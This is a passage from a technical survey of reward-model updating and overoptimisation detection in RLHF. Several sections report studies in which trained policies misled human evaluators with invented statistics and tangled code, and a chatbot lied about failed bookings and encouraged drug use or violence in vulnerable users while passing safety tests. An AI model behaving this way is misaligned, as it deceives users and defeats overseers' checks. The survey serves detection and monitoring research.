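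Retraining the reward model did not repair a policy that had already overoptimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting from the original model avoided this. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but some badly overoptimised runs never recovered. These results give some experimental support to the previous section's theoretical argument that training needs to return to an earlier policy after an alarm.

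Wolf and colleagues relate the whole loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes their future data. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy it produced yields the same reward model. The known guarantee of fast convergence to a stable reward model requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, a condition they note is generally false in RLHF. Even if the loop converged, the reward model might not be accurate, because one that has fully learned its labellers' biases is also stable.

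### Old labels with new weights

A team can also update its reward model without any later labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it on the original comparisons, but give more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. The weight of a comparison between y₁ and y₂ is

[π_now(y₁|x) π_now(y₂|x)] / [π_old(y₁|x) π_old(y₂|x)],

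where π_old is the policy that wrote the original responses. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times as much. The probability of the label itself cancels, because a person's choice between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

Reweighting matters when the reward model is too simple to fit people's preferences everywhere, like the straight line in the previous section's example about answer length. Such a model has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights move its errors away from the responses that the policy now gives. But reweighting can't supply missing evidence. In the length example, every original answer was shorter than every later one, so there would be no original answers of the later lengths to give more weight to.

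Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the reweighted reward model performs as well on the current policy's responses as any model of its kind can. But the sampling error in their bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a largest weight ten times as big requires a hundred times as many labels for the same guarantee. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues damp the weights heavily, partly by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to generate counts only about 10% more than it otherwise would.

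They tested the method on summarisation and a chatbot task, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference responses. The reweighted runs had three training stages, with a new reward model after each of the first two.

| Task and policy | Frozen reward model | Retrained on synthetic labels | Original labels reweighted |
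| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |

The middle column comes from an earlier method that samples the policy's outputs, labels them automatically, with no new human or gold judgements, and retrains the reward model on them. In three of the four settings, the policy did worse with this method than with a frozen reward model. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for the method, so they wrote their own version, and its results in the first row varied widely between seeds. Even so, this is one of the few direct measurements of a harmful update.

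The reweighted reward model accounts for only part of the improvement in the last column. The method also changes the KL penalty, so that each stage keeps the policy close to where the previous stage ended instead of to the original model. In a separate comparison on summaries, ordinary training with a frozen reward model scored 59.6%, changing only the penalty with the reward model still frozen scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. So about two thirds of the gain needed no update to the reward model, although this comparison used a single seed. The result also complicates the earlier advice to limit how far a policy moves after its reward model is frozen, because this frozen model still gave useful rewards some way from its training data.

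The method is attractive to a team that has raised an alarm because it uses only the anchor z and the policy's own probabilities. The team can stop using the later labels and still adapt its reward model to the current policy, provided that the original comparisons contain relevant information.

### Updates with an outside standard

In mathematics, a reference answer can provide a standard that the policy cannot influence. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model at every step while training a policy to solve math problems. The reward model scores a solution given the problem and the reference answer. For each update, a rule-based checker finds a solution whose final answer is right, and an assistant language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewrite.

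In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions the checker accepted were correct. However, it also wrongly rejected 204 correct solutions, out of 738 rejections in total, often because it couldn't parse an unusual format. Cooper therefore uses the checker to select correct solutions, but not to find incorrect ones. It creates those deliberately by rewriting solutions, then uses the checker only to confirm that the rewrites fail.

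A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a frozen reward model learned to earn nearly perfect training scores at around step 120. Hong and colleagues write that its accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, fell from 58% to below 52%, but their results table lists 29.7% for the frozen reward model. The policy trained with an updated reward model reached 58.05%.

The frozen model's accuracy was 89.4% on a benchmark for judging mathematics solutions, and the updated model's stayed around 89.7% throughout training. Only the frozen model collapsed under optimisation, so a team can't rely on a fixed benchmark to decide whether a reward model is safe to freeze.

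Cooper's updated reward model added little to the checker that anchored it. Training with the checker directly as the reward gave 57.55% on MATH500 and an average of 57.5% across five benchmarks. Cooper averaged 58.0%, and the gap was similar for a second policy. A team with a reliable checker could therefore get most of the benefit without a learned reward model. The method can't be used without such a checker, and there usually isn't one for questions of taste or helpfulness.

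An experiment in video generation separates updating the reward model from limiting the optimisation against it. *CoRe* retrains its reward model on the generator's latest videos and on pairs of real videos in which one is preferred. A first version pushed the generator towards a fixed high score that it never reached, so the pressure never stopped. The full version stops pushing once a generated video scores as high as a matching real one, and pulls its internal features towards those of the real video. The table gives scores for the amount of motion, for image quality and for the average of six such measures.

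| Reward model and generator's target | Training step | Motion | Image quality | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward training | – | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Frozen | 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Updated, fixed high target | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Updated, fixed high target | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| Updated, tied to real videos | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

The run with the fixed target first improved and then collapsed into nearly still videos, which score well on consistency between frames because hardly anything changes. Constant retraining did not prevent this. The full version avoided it up to step 600, where the reported run ends, so the anchors may only have delayed a collapse. The improvement over the pretrained generator is also uncertain. Two other runs in the appendix with the same kind of objective average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the generator without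 reward training.

*CoRe* also suggests that a team may have little time to run a conflict check. With a frozen reward model and no other restraint, the videos began to blur at around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. The full method refits the reward model ten times for every generator step. A conflict check that needs a hundred posterior refits and a new batch of human labels would be too slow for such a loop, so it would have to happen between training runs.

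Some systems accept or reject each proposed update separately. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains policies for creative writing and roleplay with a scoring system in which a language model applies written criteria and rules for combining them. Every five training steps, an AI designer examines recent responses, proposes changes to the scoring system and tests them on the same set of responses. If no proposal is an improvement, the current system stays in place.

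On roleplay, the resulting policy scored 65.7, compared with 60.9 before training. Removing the option to reject every proposal lowered the score to 63.9. A policy trained from the start with the final version of the scoring system scored only 60.6. The scoring system that suited the policy at the end of training worked poorly at the beginning, so a team that plans to freeze its reward model can't wait for the best version and use it throughout. The differences on writing were much smaller, with scores of 57.0 for the full method and 56.8 without rejection.

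Other language models made every judgement in the *EvoRS* experiment, including the final scores. Li and colleagues used three judges that were not used in training, which guards against the policy having fitted one judge's quirks but offers less protection against preferences that language models share.

### Labels that get worse as the policy improves

Unlike the gold model, human labellers can be misled by the policy they are judging. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a policy's answers from before and after ordinary RLHF, on tasks with known right answers. In the question-answering task, evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, with the policy arguing for one of them. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and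 could run their own tests.

For question answering, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model specific to the task and another against a general one trained on public chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. All figures in the table are percentages. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

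| Task and reward | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after | False positives before | False positives after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The policies became barely more accurate, but evaluators approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The policies had learned to invent statistics, to argue consistently for a wrong answer and to write tangled code that still passed the tests people were likely to try. A policy trained on correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

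An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing, so adding more labels of this kind makes the result less accurate. If every question is equally hard and labellers err independently, the majority of 25 labellers picks the right answer about 76% of the time at the original error rate and about 19% of the time at the later rate. Pooling equal numbers of old and new labels gives an average error rate of 50.7%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

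That calculation is an inference about what an update would do, because Wen and colleagues never retrained a reward model on the later judgements. A reward model retrained on them might still learn something useful, for instance from the questions on which people weren't fooled. The experiments also date from 2024 and used 7-billion-parameter policies. More capable policies might mislead people more effectively or might be right more often, and labellers with better tools might catch more errors.

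A conflict check would probably not have detected the error. The policy was trained to produce outputs that its reward function favoured, and people approved of those outputs more often, so the later labels agreed with the reward. When both sources contain the error, only a third source can expose it. Here that source was a set of answers that other people had worked out without a time limit.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal involved in the GPT-4o update. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on ratings from users simulated by other language models. There was no separate reward model, so the ratings shaped the policy directly. The chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In therapy-like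 conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward it for doing so.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change in the chatbot.

An average over all the labels would hardly detect it either. In a batch of 1,000 ratings, about 20 would come from vulnerable users. If all 20 switched from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the overall approval rate would rise by 2 percentage points, while the standard deviation from chance alone is 1.6 points when approval is near 50%. A conflict check would need reference pairs for that group, and a team would have to know that the group existed.

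Williams and colleagues also tried something close to pooling. They mixed established safety data, including human preference comparisons, into every round of training. Even when this made up as much as three quarters of the training data, the harmful behaviour hardly declined, although the chatbot's results on safety tests improved. Pooling was the best policy in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, where old and new labels came from the same honest source. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the old data presumably contained little about how to treat the vulnerable users, so they couldn't outweigh the new ratings on the one question where those ratings were wrong.

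Dropping only the suspicious labels had mixed results. The researchers used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. The filter had missed the labels that rewarded this subtler deception.

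### Rewards from the policy itself

If the policy grades its own work, no outside judgement limits the errors. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a common version in which a policy answers the same question many times and every answer that agrees with the majority gets a reward of 1. Suppose 70% of the answers agree on a wrong result, 20% are right and 10% are wrong in some other way. The majority is rewarded when it shouldn't be, and the right answers go unrewarded, so 90% of the rewards are wrong. If the majority had been right, all the rewards would have been correct. The rewards therefore get worse as the policy becomes more confident in a mistake.

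Rewarding each answer with its share of the vote reduces this problem. In the same example, the average error falls from 0.90 to 0.66, because the wrong majority answer earns 0.7 instead of 1 and the right answers earn 0.2 instead of 0.

Tan and colleagues started with correct rewards on arithmetic problems and corrupted them in controlled ways to see which kinds of error do the most harm. As the error rate rose, training became slower and reached a lower accuracy, and beyond some point it collapsed. At the same error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, because a missing reward weakens a correct update, whereas an undeserved reward pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. Tying the rewards more closely to the policy's own answers strengthened correct updates when the majority answer was right and harmful updates when it was wrong.

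These corruptions affected the policy's rewards, not the labels used to train a reward model, so the result applies to iterated RLHF only by analogy. The analogy is still worrying because the human evaluators' false positive rates rose sharply in the previous experiments, and accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting correct ones.

Tan and colleagues reduced the problem by taking rewards from several different policies, whose mistakes overlap less. Their method beat the best single-policy alternative by 6.2% but remained 3.6% below training with verified answers.

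### Which mistake costs more

None of these studies ran the Bayesian conflict check, so they can't show how often it would prevent either mistake. They do suggest when a team should worry more about one mistake than the other.

Updating is better when the accuracy of the later labels doesn't depend on the policy, as with reference answers or labellers who have the time and means to check what they read. The case for updating is stronger if the policy will keep training and the original comparisons barely cover its current outputs. If labellers make more errors as the policy gets more persuasive, or if the labels come from the policy's own judgements, cutting the later labels is better. When only a small group of users gives misleading feedback, removing the ratings entirely is safer than relying on older data to outweigh them.

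A wrong cut is also easier to undo than a missed one. The unused labels are still in storage, and the team can add them after checking a sample. To recover from a missed cut, the team has to remove the bad batch, retrain the reward model and return to a policy from before the update. Any batches collected in the meantime describe the outputs of a policy that the bad labels helped to shape. A team that can pause its policy therefore risks less by cutting. If training has to continue, a frozen reward model may fail within about a hundred steps, so updating against even a narrow outside standard becomes more attractive.

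The four-round design of Wolf and colleagues could be used to test the conflict check. An experimenter could bias the gold model's labels in some rounds, for example towards longer answers, and leave them correct in others. One policy would train on all batches pooled, another would drop every later batch, and a third would drop a batch only after an alarm. Scoring all three with the unbiased gold model would measure the harm from training on biased labels and from discarding correct ones on the same scale.

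## Experiments on detecting conflict

The Bayesian check has not been tested on reward models, but researchers have tried other ways to detect when a reward estimate no longer fits the evidence. The closest precedents come from robotics, where a person's input can conflict with every objective the robot can represent. Detectors for language models mostly compare models with each other, or the current policy with its starting point, and few use new human labels.

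### Learning less from input that no objective explains

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied a robot arm that uses people's demonstrations and pushes to learn what they want. Its designers give the arm a short list of features that people might care about, such as how close a cup stays to the table. If someone pushes the arm for a reason that isn't on the list, the usual learning method still changes the weights of the listed features, as if the push were about them.

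Their method adds a confidence parameter β (unrelated to the KL penalty's weight) to the model of human behaviour. The probability that a person demonstrates a path x is proportional to

exp(−β θᵀΦ(x)),

where Φ(x) lists the path's total for each feature and θ contains the weights. A large β means that people nearly always choose paths with a low weighted total. If β is 0, every path is equally likely. The robot updates its beliefs about θ and β together. It also fixes the length of θ so that β has a definite meaning.

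If some θ makes the demonstration look efficient, the robot's belief concentrates on that θ and a high β. If none does, a low β explains the demonstration best. At β = 0 the demonstration is equally likely under every θ, so the belief about θ doesn't change. This amounts to a cut without a separate test for conflict. Like the bias parameters η in the two-module model, β can account for a discrepancy that would otherwise distort the parameters of interest.

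Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with high confidence. Distance from the person's body was not one of the features, and when people were told to keep the cup away from themselves, the robot had low confidence in every objective.

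When the person stood in a different place, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from one of them that the person cared about the laptop. The robot also made the opposite error of being unsure about the right objective. People who tried to keep the cup near the table mostly lowered it gradually, whereas the best path under the robot's definition went straight down. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot identified the objective clearly only after combining all 12.

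The full calculation was too slow for corrections made while the arm was moving, so Bobu and colleagues estimated confidence from each push:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in the push and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. The estimate is high when someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, because little effort is wasted, and low when the push is mostly sideways and lowers the cup only a little.

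To interpret these estimates, they recorded pushes from 12 more people, whose instructions determined whether each push concerned a listed feature. They fitted one distribution of β̂ to the pushes that the robot could explain and another to those it could not. The robot then scales each update according to the probability that it can explain the push.

A third group of 12 people corrected the arm on four tasks, using both this method and one that learned equally from every push. The new method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the robot couldn't represent what people were correcting, but the two methods didn't differ significantly when it could. Participants' ratings of the methods differed significantly on unintended learning, but not on whether the robot had completed the task.

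These experiments used real people and inputs whose purpose the researchers knew, a combination that is rare in the language-model work. But calibrating the corrections method required examples of both kinds of input. A team training a reward model would need batches of labels it knew to be sound and others it knew to be biased. The Bayesian check instead gets its threshold from simulated labels, which takes less effort but relies on the model that generates them.

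Applying the method to a whole batch of labels would also be crude. If the reward gap between two answers is 1, the model predicts that people choose the better one 73% of the time. If labellers do so only 60% of the time, the fitted β is 0.41, and the reward model learns less from every label in the batch, including the sound ones. Bobu and colleagues also expect detection to get harder as the set of possible objectives grows, because almost any single input will fit at least one of them. A neural reward model can represent a very large set of objectives, so only a large and varied batch would show that none of them fits.

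### Keeping both answers open

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider what to do when two sources have produced conflicting reward functions and nobody knows which is wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake.

Applying Bayes' rule by multiplying the two likelihoods can give a poor answer here. In the earlier flattery example, each source's estimate lies 10.6 posterior standard deviations from the pooled estimate, so the posterior effectively rules out both sources' estimates.

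Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a broader distribution. To draw one reward function from it, the algorithm does the following:

1. Choose a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours. Each comes from an agent pursuing the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent pursuing the second.
3. Find a single reward function that explains the whole set, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

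Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, when rewards are linear in the features, an agent pursuing any reward from this distribution has average features that are a mixture of those produced by pursuing the two original rewards. Its true return therefore lies between the true returns from pursuing those two rewards. For example, if pursuing the first reward gives a true return of 10 and pursuing the second gives 2, pursuing any reward from the distribution gives between 2 and 10. The guarantee does not help when both sources are wrong in the same way, because the mixture then contains the same mistake.

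A variant, MIRD-IF, also considers rewards that take some feature weights from one source and the rest from the other. The researchers compared MIRD and MIRD-IF in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One reward gave 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other gave 3 for toast and none for cake, and both gave 1 for pasta. The agent tries not to lose options that may turn out to be valuable. With MIRD it made dough, which suits both sources. With MIRD-IF it left the flour alone, because pasta is the best choice under one combination of weights, which gives no points for cake or toast.

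MIRD suits conflicts in which one source is right, while MIRD-IF also allows for each source being wrong about something different. The kitchen test had only a few features and five random seeds, so it illustrates the logic but doesn't show that the method would work for a language model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that running inverse reinforcement learning for every sample could take too much computation in realistic settings.

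A team could use the idea without the algorithm. It could keep one reward model fitted to the original comparisons and another fitted to both sources, and change the policy only where both models score the change as an improvement. This would be slower than trusting either source, but the team could investigate before choosing between them.

### Two reward models from one dataset

A simple detector for language models is a second reward model that is not used to train the policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* split a dataset of about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then optimised policies against one reward model and scored their outputs with the other.

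The experiment covered seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Scores from the reward model used for training agreed closely at first with those from a second reward model not used for training. After about 150,000 training samples, the scores diverged, and the model used for training gave the higher average score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

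The two halves contain different comparisons from the same labellers, so the gap mainly reflects what each reward model learned by chance from its own half. The paper warns that both models may fail in the same way, and some of its other findings suggest how. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken links, and both halves presumably include such choices. The reward models also scored a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know".

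When two reward models share errors, the gap between their scores understates how much the first model overrates a response. Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.5, and a policy finds the response that the first model scores highest among 10,000 equally good ones. The first model overrates that response by 3.9 on average and the second by 1.9, so the team observes a gap of about 1.9, half the true error. With a correlation of 0.9, the gap is 0.4.

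A growing gap is a reason to stop optimising the policy or to collect labels on its outputs, which the same researchers did weekly. But the experiment contains no later signal, so it doesn't show whether such labels would be trustworthy.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble extends this comparison to several reward models. Developers can average the models' scores, or subtract a penalty where they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. On data like their training data, the 25 models in each set had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

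On summarisation and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. As reinforcement learning progressed on the summarisation task, the models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's outputs, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Disagreement can therefore indicate, without new labels, that the policy has moved beyond the data that determined the reward.

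Models from different pretraining runs also made a better ensemble. For summaries, the researchers chose the best of several candidates by the average score of five large reward models. A still larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's output 90% of the time when the five came from different pretraining runs, and 87.3% of the time when they shared one. When a single reward model chose the summary, the figure was 85.3%.

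Even the more diverse ensembles missed some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. On the summarisation task, outputs doubled in length and copied more of the source. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members scored these changes as improvements, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved far from the training data, where every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

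They also compared two judges of the finished policies: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and a general language model instructed to choose between answers. The language model's judgements revealed more reward hacking. A held-out reward model can thus rate policies too favourably if it shares training data with the reward model under test, even if it is much larger.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses such errors. They write each evaluator's score as the response's true quality plus an error. Suppose there are J evaluators whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. After removing any constant offsets between evaluators, the two quantities of interest are

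variance of the average score's error = σ²[1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ],

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ),

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the individual scores and their mean. With five evaluators and σ = 1, independent errors give a variance of 0.20 and a disagreement of 0.80. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance rises to 0.84 and disagreement falls to 0.16. The less reliable ensemble looks much more unanimous.

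Statistics computed from the scores alone can't detect an error that every evaluator shares. If every evaluator overrates a response by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if the response were one point better and nobody had overrated it. Distinguishing these cases takes an outside measure of quality.

The outside measure can also be wrong. If a team subtracts a noisy quality score from each evaluator's score, the noise looks like an error that all the evaluators share. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve the problem, but Afrin and Shihab found them hard to get. Scores from two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, a team's conclusions would often depend on which judge it picked.

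They then used evaluators to choose among 32 attempted answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging five evaluators' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single evaluator, and reduced how much the winning score overstated quality. More complex ways of combining the scores were no better than a simple average at choosing correct answers. The model that wrote the attempts solved only about 3% of the problems on a single try, so these comparisons rest on few correct answers.

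### Outliers in a reward model's representation

Other detectors look for unusual outputs. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that first compresses each response into a short list of numbers, its latent representation, and computes the reward from that list alone. Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − γ I(X; S | Y),

where X is the pair of responses, S the latent representation, Y the human choice and γ a weight. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term favours representations that predict people's choices. The second penalises any further information about the responses, which should discourage the model from using irrelevant features.

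After ordinary reinforcement learning, many of the policy's responses were outliers in this latent space, far from the starting model's responses. GPT-4 labelled responses as overoptimised if they showed symptoms such as excessive caution or repetitive text, and most of the responses labelled overoptimised were outliers. In reward models without the compression step, outliers and overoptimisation were not strongly linked.

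The Cluster Separation Index turns this pattern into a number. The method groups the policy's responses into clusters, measures the distance dᵢ from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting model, and adds up the distances weighted by the number of responses nᵢ in each cluster:

CSI = ∑ᵢ nᵢdᵢ.

In a run on helpfulness data, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high for a policy trained with a standard reward model. It remained much lower for one trained with the new reward model. *InfoRM* proposes the index as a trigger for stopping training early. But the index has no natural threshold, because scoring twice as many responses with the same spread would double it.

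A later version addresses the threshold. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far each response s lies from the starting model's distribution, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's responses in the latent space. If those responses follow a normal distribution, D² has a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for every new response. The method counts a response as an outlier if its p-value falls below a threshold such as 0.01. The share of outliers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP.

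A team can use MOP to decide when to stop training. If the normal approximation holds, about 10 out of 1,000 responses from the starting model should be outliers, with a standard deviation of about 3. Finding 20 after some training would be a clear sign of change, and if the count kept rising, that would be a reason to stop early. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers, while those that didn't stayed close to the starting distribution.

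The p-value measures whether a response is unusual for the starting model, not whether people would dislike it. It could therefore flag a useful new style of answer and miss flattery that the starting model already produced. The same paper uses the distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning. This may prevent some reward hacking, but it weakens the alarm because training then pushes the policy to avoid outliers regardless of their quality.

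*It Takes Two*, a 2024 paper by Lu, Shen and colleagues, introduces SEAM, a metric that scores training prompts by how poorly the judgements of the policy and its reward model match. Developers can then leave out the worst-matched prompts before reinforcement learning. SEAM needs no new human labels, but without them it cannot detect an error that both models make.

### Falling scores on outside evaluations

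A team can also watch for overoptimisation with a separate evaluation of the policy. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping a run once its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeping the best earlier checkpoint. They designed the rule for cloud platforms where many customers share processors, so stopping a failing run also frees capacity for others.

The experiment tested the stopping rules in a simulation, with no actual model training. The simulator generated 200 jobs at a time, 80% of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score rose, peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through, and then fell. In the others it kept rising, apart from noise. The stopping rules had no access to the labels that separated the two kinds of run.

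| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two falls in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF run halfway | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimising, and recall is the share of overoptimising runs that the rule stopped. The second rule failed because the simulated training loss levelled off at about the same time in both kinds of run. The simulator's design therefore makes the training loss uninformative. It also makes the evaluation score informative, because it defines overoptimisation by a falling score. The figures show that the rule based on the evaluation score works if real runs behave like the simulated ones.

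The rule may work badly when evaluation scores level off, as real ones often do. If three scores differ only by independent noise, they have a one in six chance of coming in descending order. Over six evaluations on a plateau, the chance of at least two falls in a row is 52%. The rule could therefore stop many runs that had merely finished improving. These stops would do little harm to the model, since the rule keeps the best checkpoint, but they would be poor evidence of reward hacking.

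When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the evaluation noise to 0.12 on the score's scale, precision fell to 81.1%, recall fell to 69.6%, and the false positive rate rose to 14.0%. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with less than 1% when evaluating after every 30%. They have not yet replayed the rule on real training records, which they describe as the main validation still missing.

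More basically, a team has to choose the right evaluation. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no change in a chatbot that had learned to manipulate a small group of users. A rule based on those scores would have let the training continue.

### The methods side by side

The table includes the proposed Bayesian check and a trusted audit, in which careful people label a small sample of the current policy's outputs.

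| Method | What it compares | New labels needed? | Calibrated threshold? | Decision it informs | Errors it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence estimates, Bobu and colleagues | Human input and every objective the robot can represent | Yes, the input itself | For corrections, from examples of known type | How much to learn from an input | Input that a wrong objective happens to explain |
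| MIRD | Two conflicting reward functions | No | No threshold | How to act while the conflict is unresolved | Errors in both rewards |
| Split-data reward models | Two models' scores for the policy's outputs | No | No | When to stop optimising | Errors common to both halves |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several models' scores for a response | No | No | Which scores to distrust | Errors that all members share |
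| Cluster Separation Index | Current and starting responses in latent space | No | No | When to stop optimising | Bad responses that resemble the starting ones |
| MOP | The same responses, using Mahalanobis distance | No | Yes, if the starting responses are normally distributed | When to stop optimising | Bad responses that resemble the starting ones |
| SEAM | The policy's and the reward model's judgements | No | No | Which prompts to train on | Errors that both models make |
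| EvalStop | Successive evaluation scores | Depends on the evaluation | No, a fixed rule of two falls | When to stop, and which checkpoint to keep | Harm that the evaluation doesn't measure |
| Trusted audit | Disputed labels and careful labels | Yes | Yes, from sampling error | Which source to believe | Problems outside the sample, and careful labellers' own mistakes |
| Bayesian conflict check | Reward estimates before and after the later labels | Yes, the later labels | Yes, by simulation, if the model is right | Whether to investigate or cut the later labels | Errors in both sources, and conflicts where original data are sparse |

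Four of these methods help a team decide when to stop optimising the policy. Only the confidence estimates, the audit and the Bayesian check directly address whether to learn from new human input. None of the experiments compared the detectors on the same batches of sound and biased labels, so the results don't support ranking them by how many biased batches they would catch.

### What the Bayesian check would add

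A team with a held-out reward model can already check roughly for conflict by testing whether the model's predictions disagree with the later labels more than usual. In the flattery example, the model predicts an even split, but the later labellers chose flattery 82% of the time, so the team can easily see the discrepancy without computing a posterior.

But that comparison doesn't account for how much evidence the prediction rests on. If the team treats the prediction as exact, the later estimate lies 15 standard deviations from it whether there were 400 original comparisons or four. In the earlier calculations, the Bayesian check put the estimate 10.6 standard deviations from the prediction with 400 comparisons and 1.5 with four. This sensitivity to the amount of original data is the main thing the Bayesian check would add to a held-out reward model.

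An ensemble could provide some of the same information, since its members should disagree more where the original data are sparse. But a small ensemble is too coarse for a formal test. Even if a new estimate came from the same distribution as the estimates of five ensemble members, it would fall outside their range a third of the time. Reducing that rate to 5% without assuming a shape for the distribution would take 39 members. One of the Bayesian reward heads described earlier would need much less compute, though its posterior also has to be wide enough where the data are sparse.

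Unlike the Bayesian check, a trusted audit can show which source is right. It can also reveal an error that both sources share. In the earlier example about supporting citations, 40 careful comparisons were enough to choose between the two sources. The audit is therefore the better choice for a team that can use only one of these tools.

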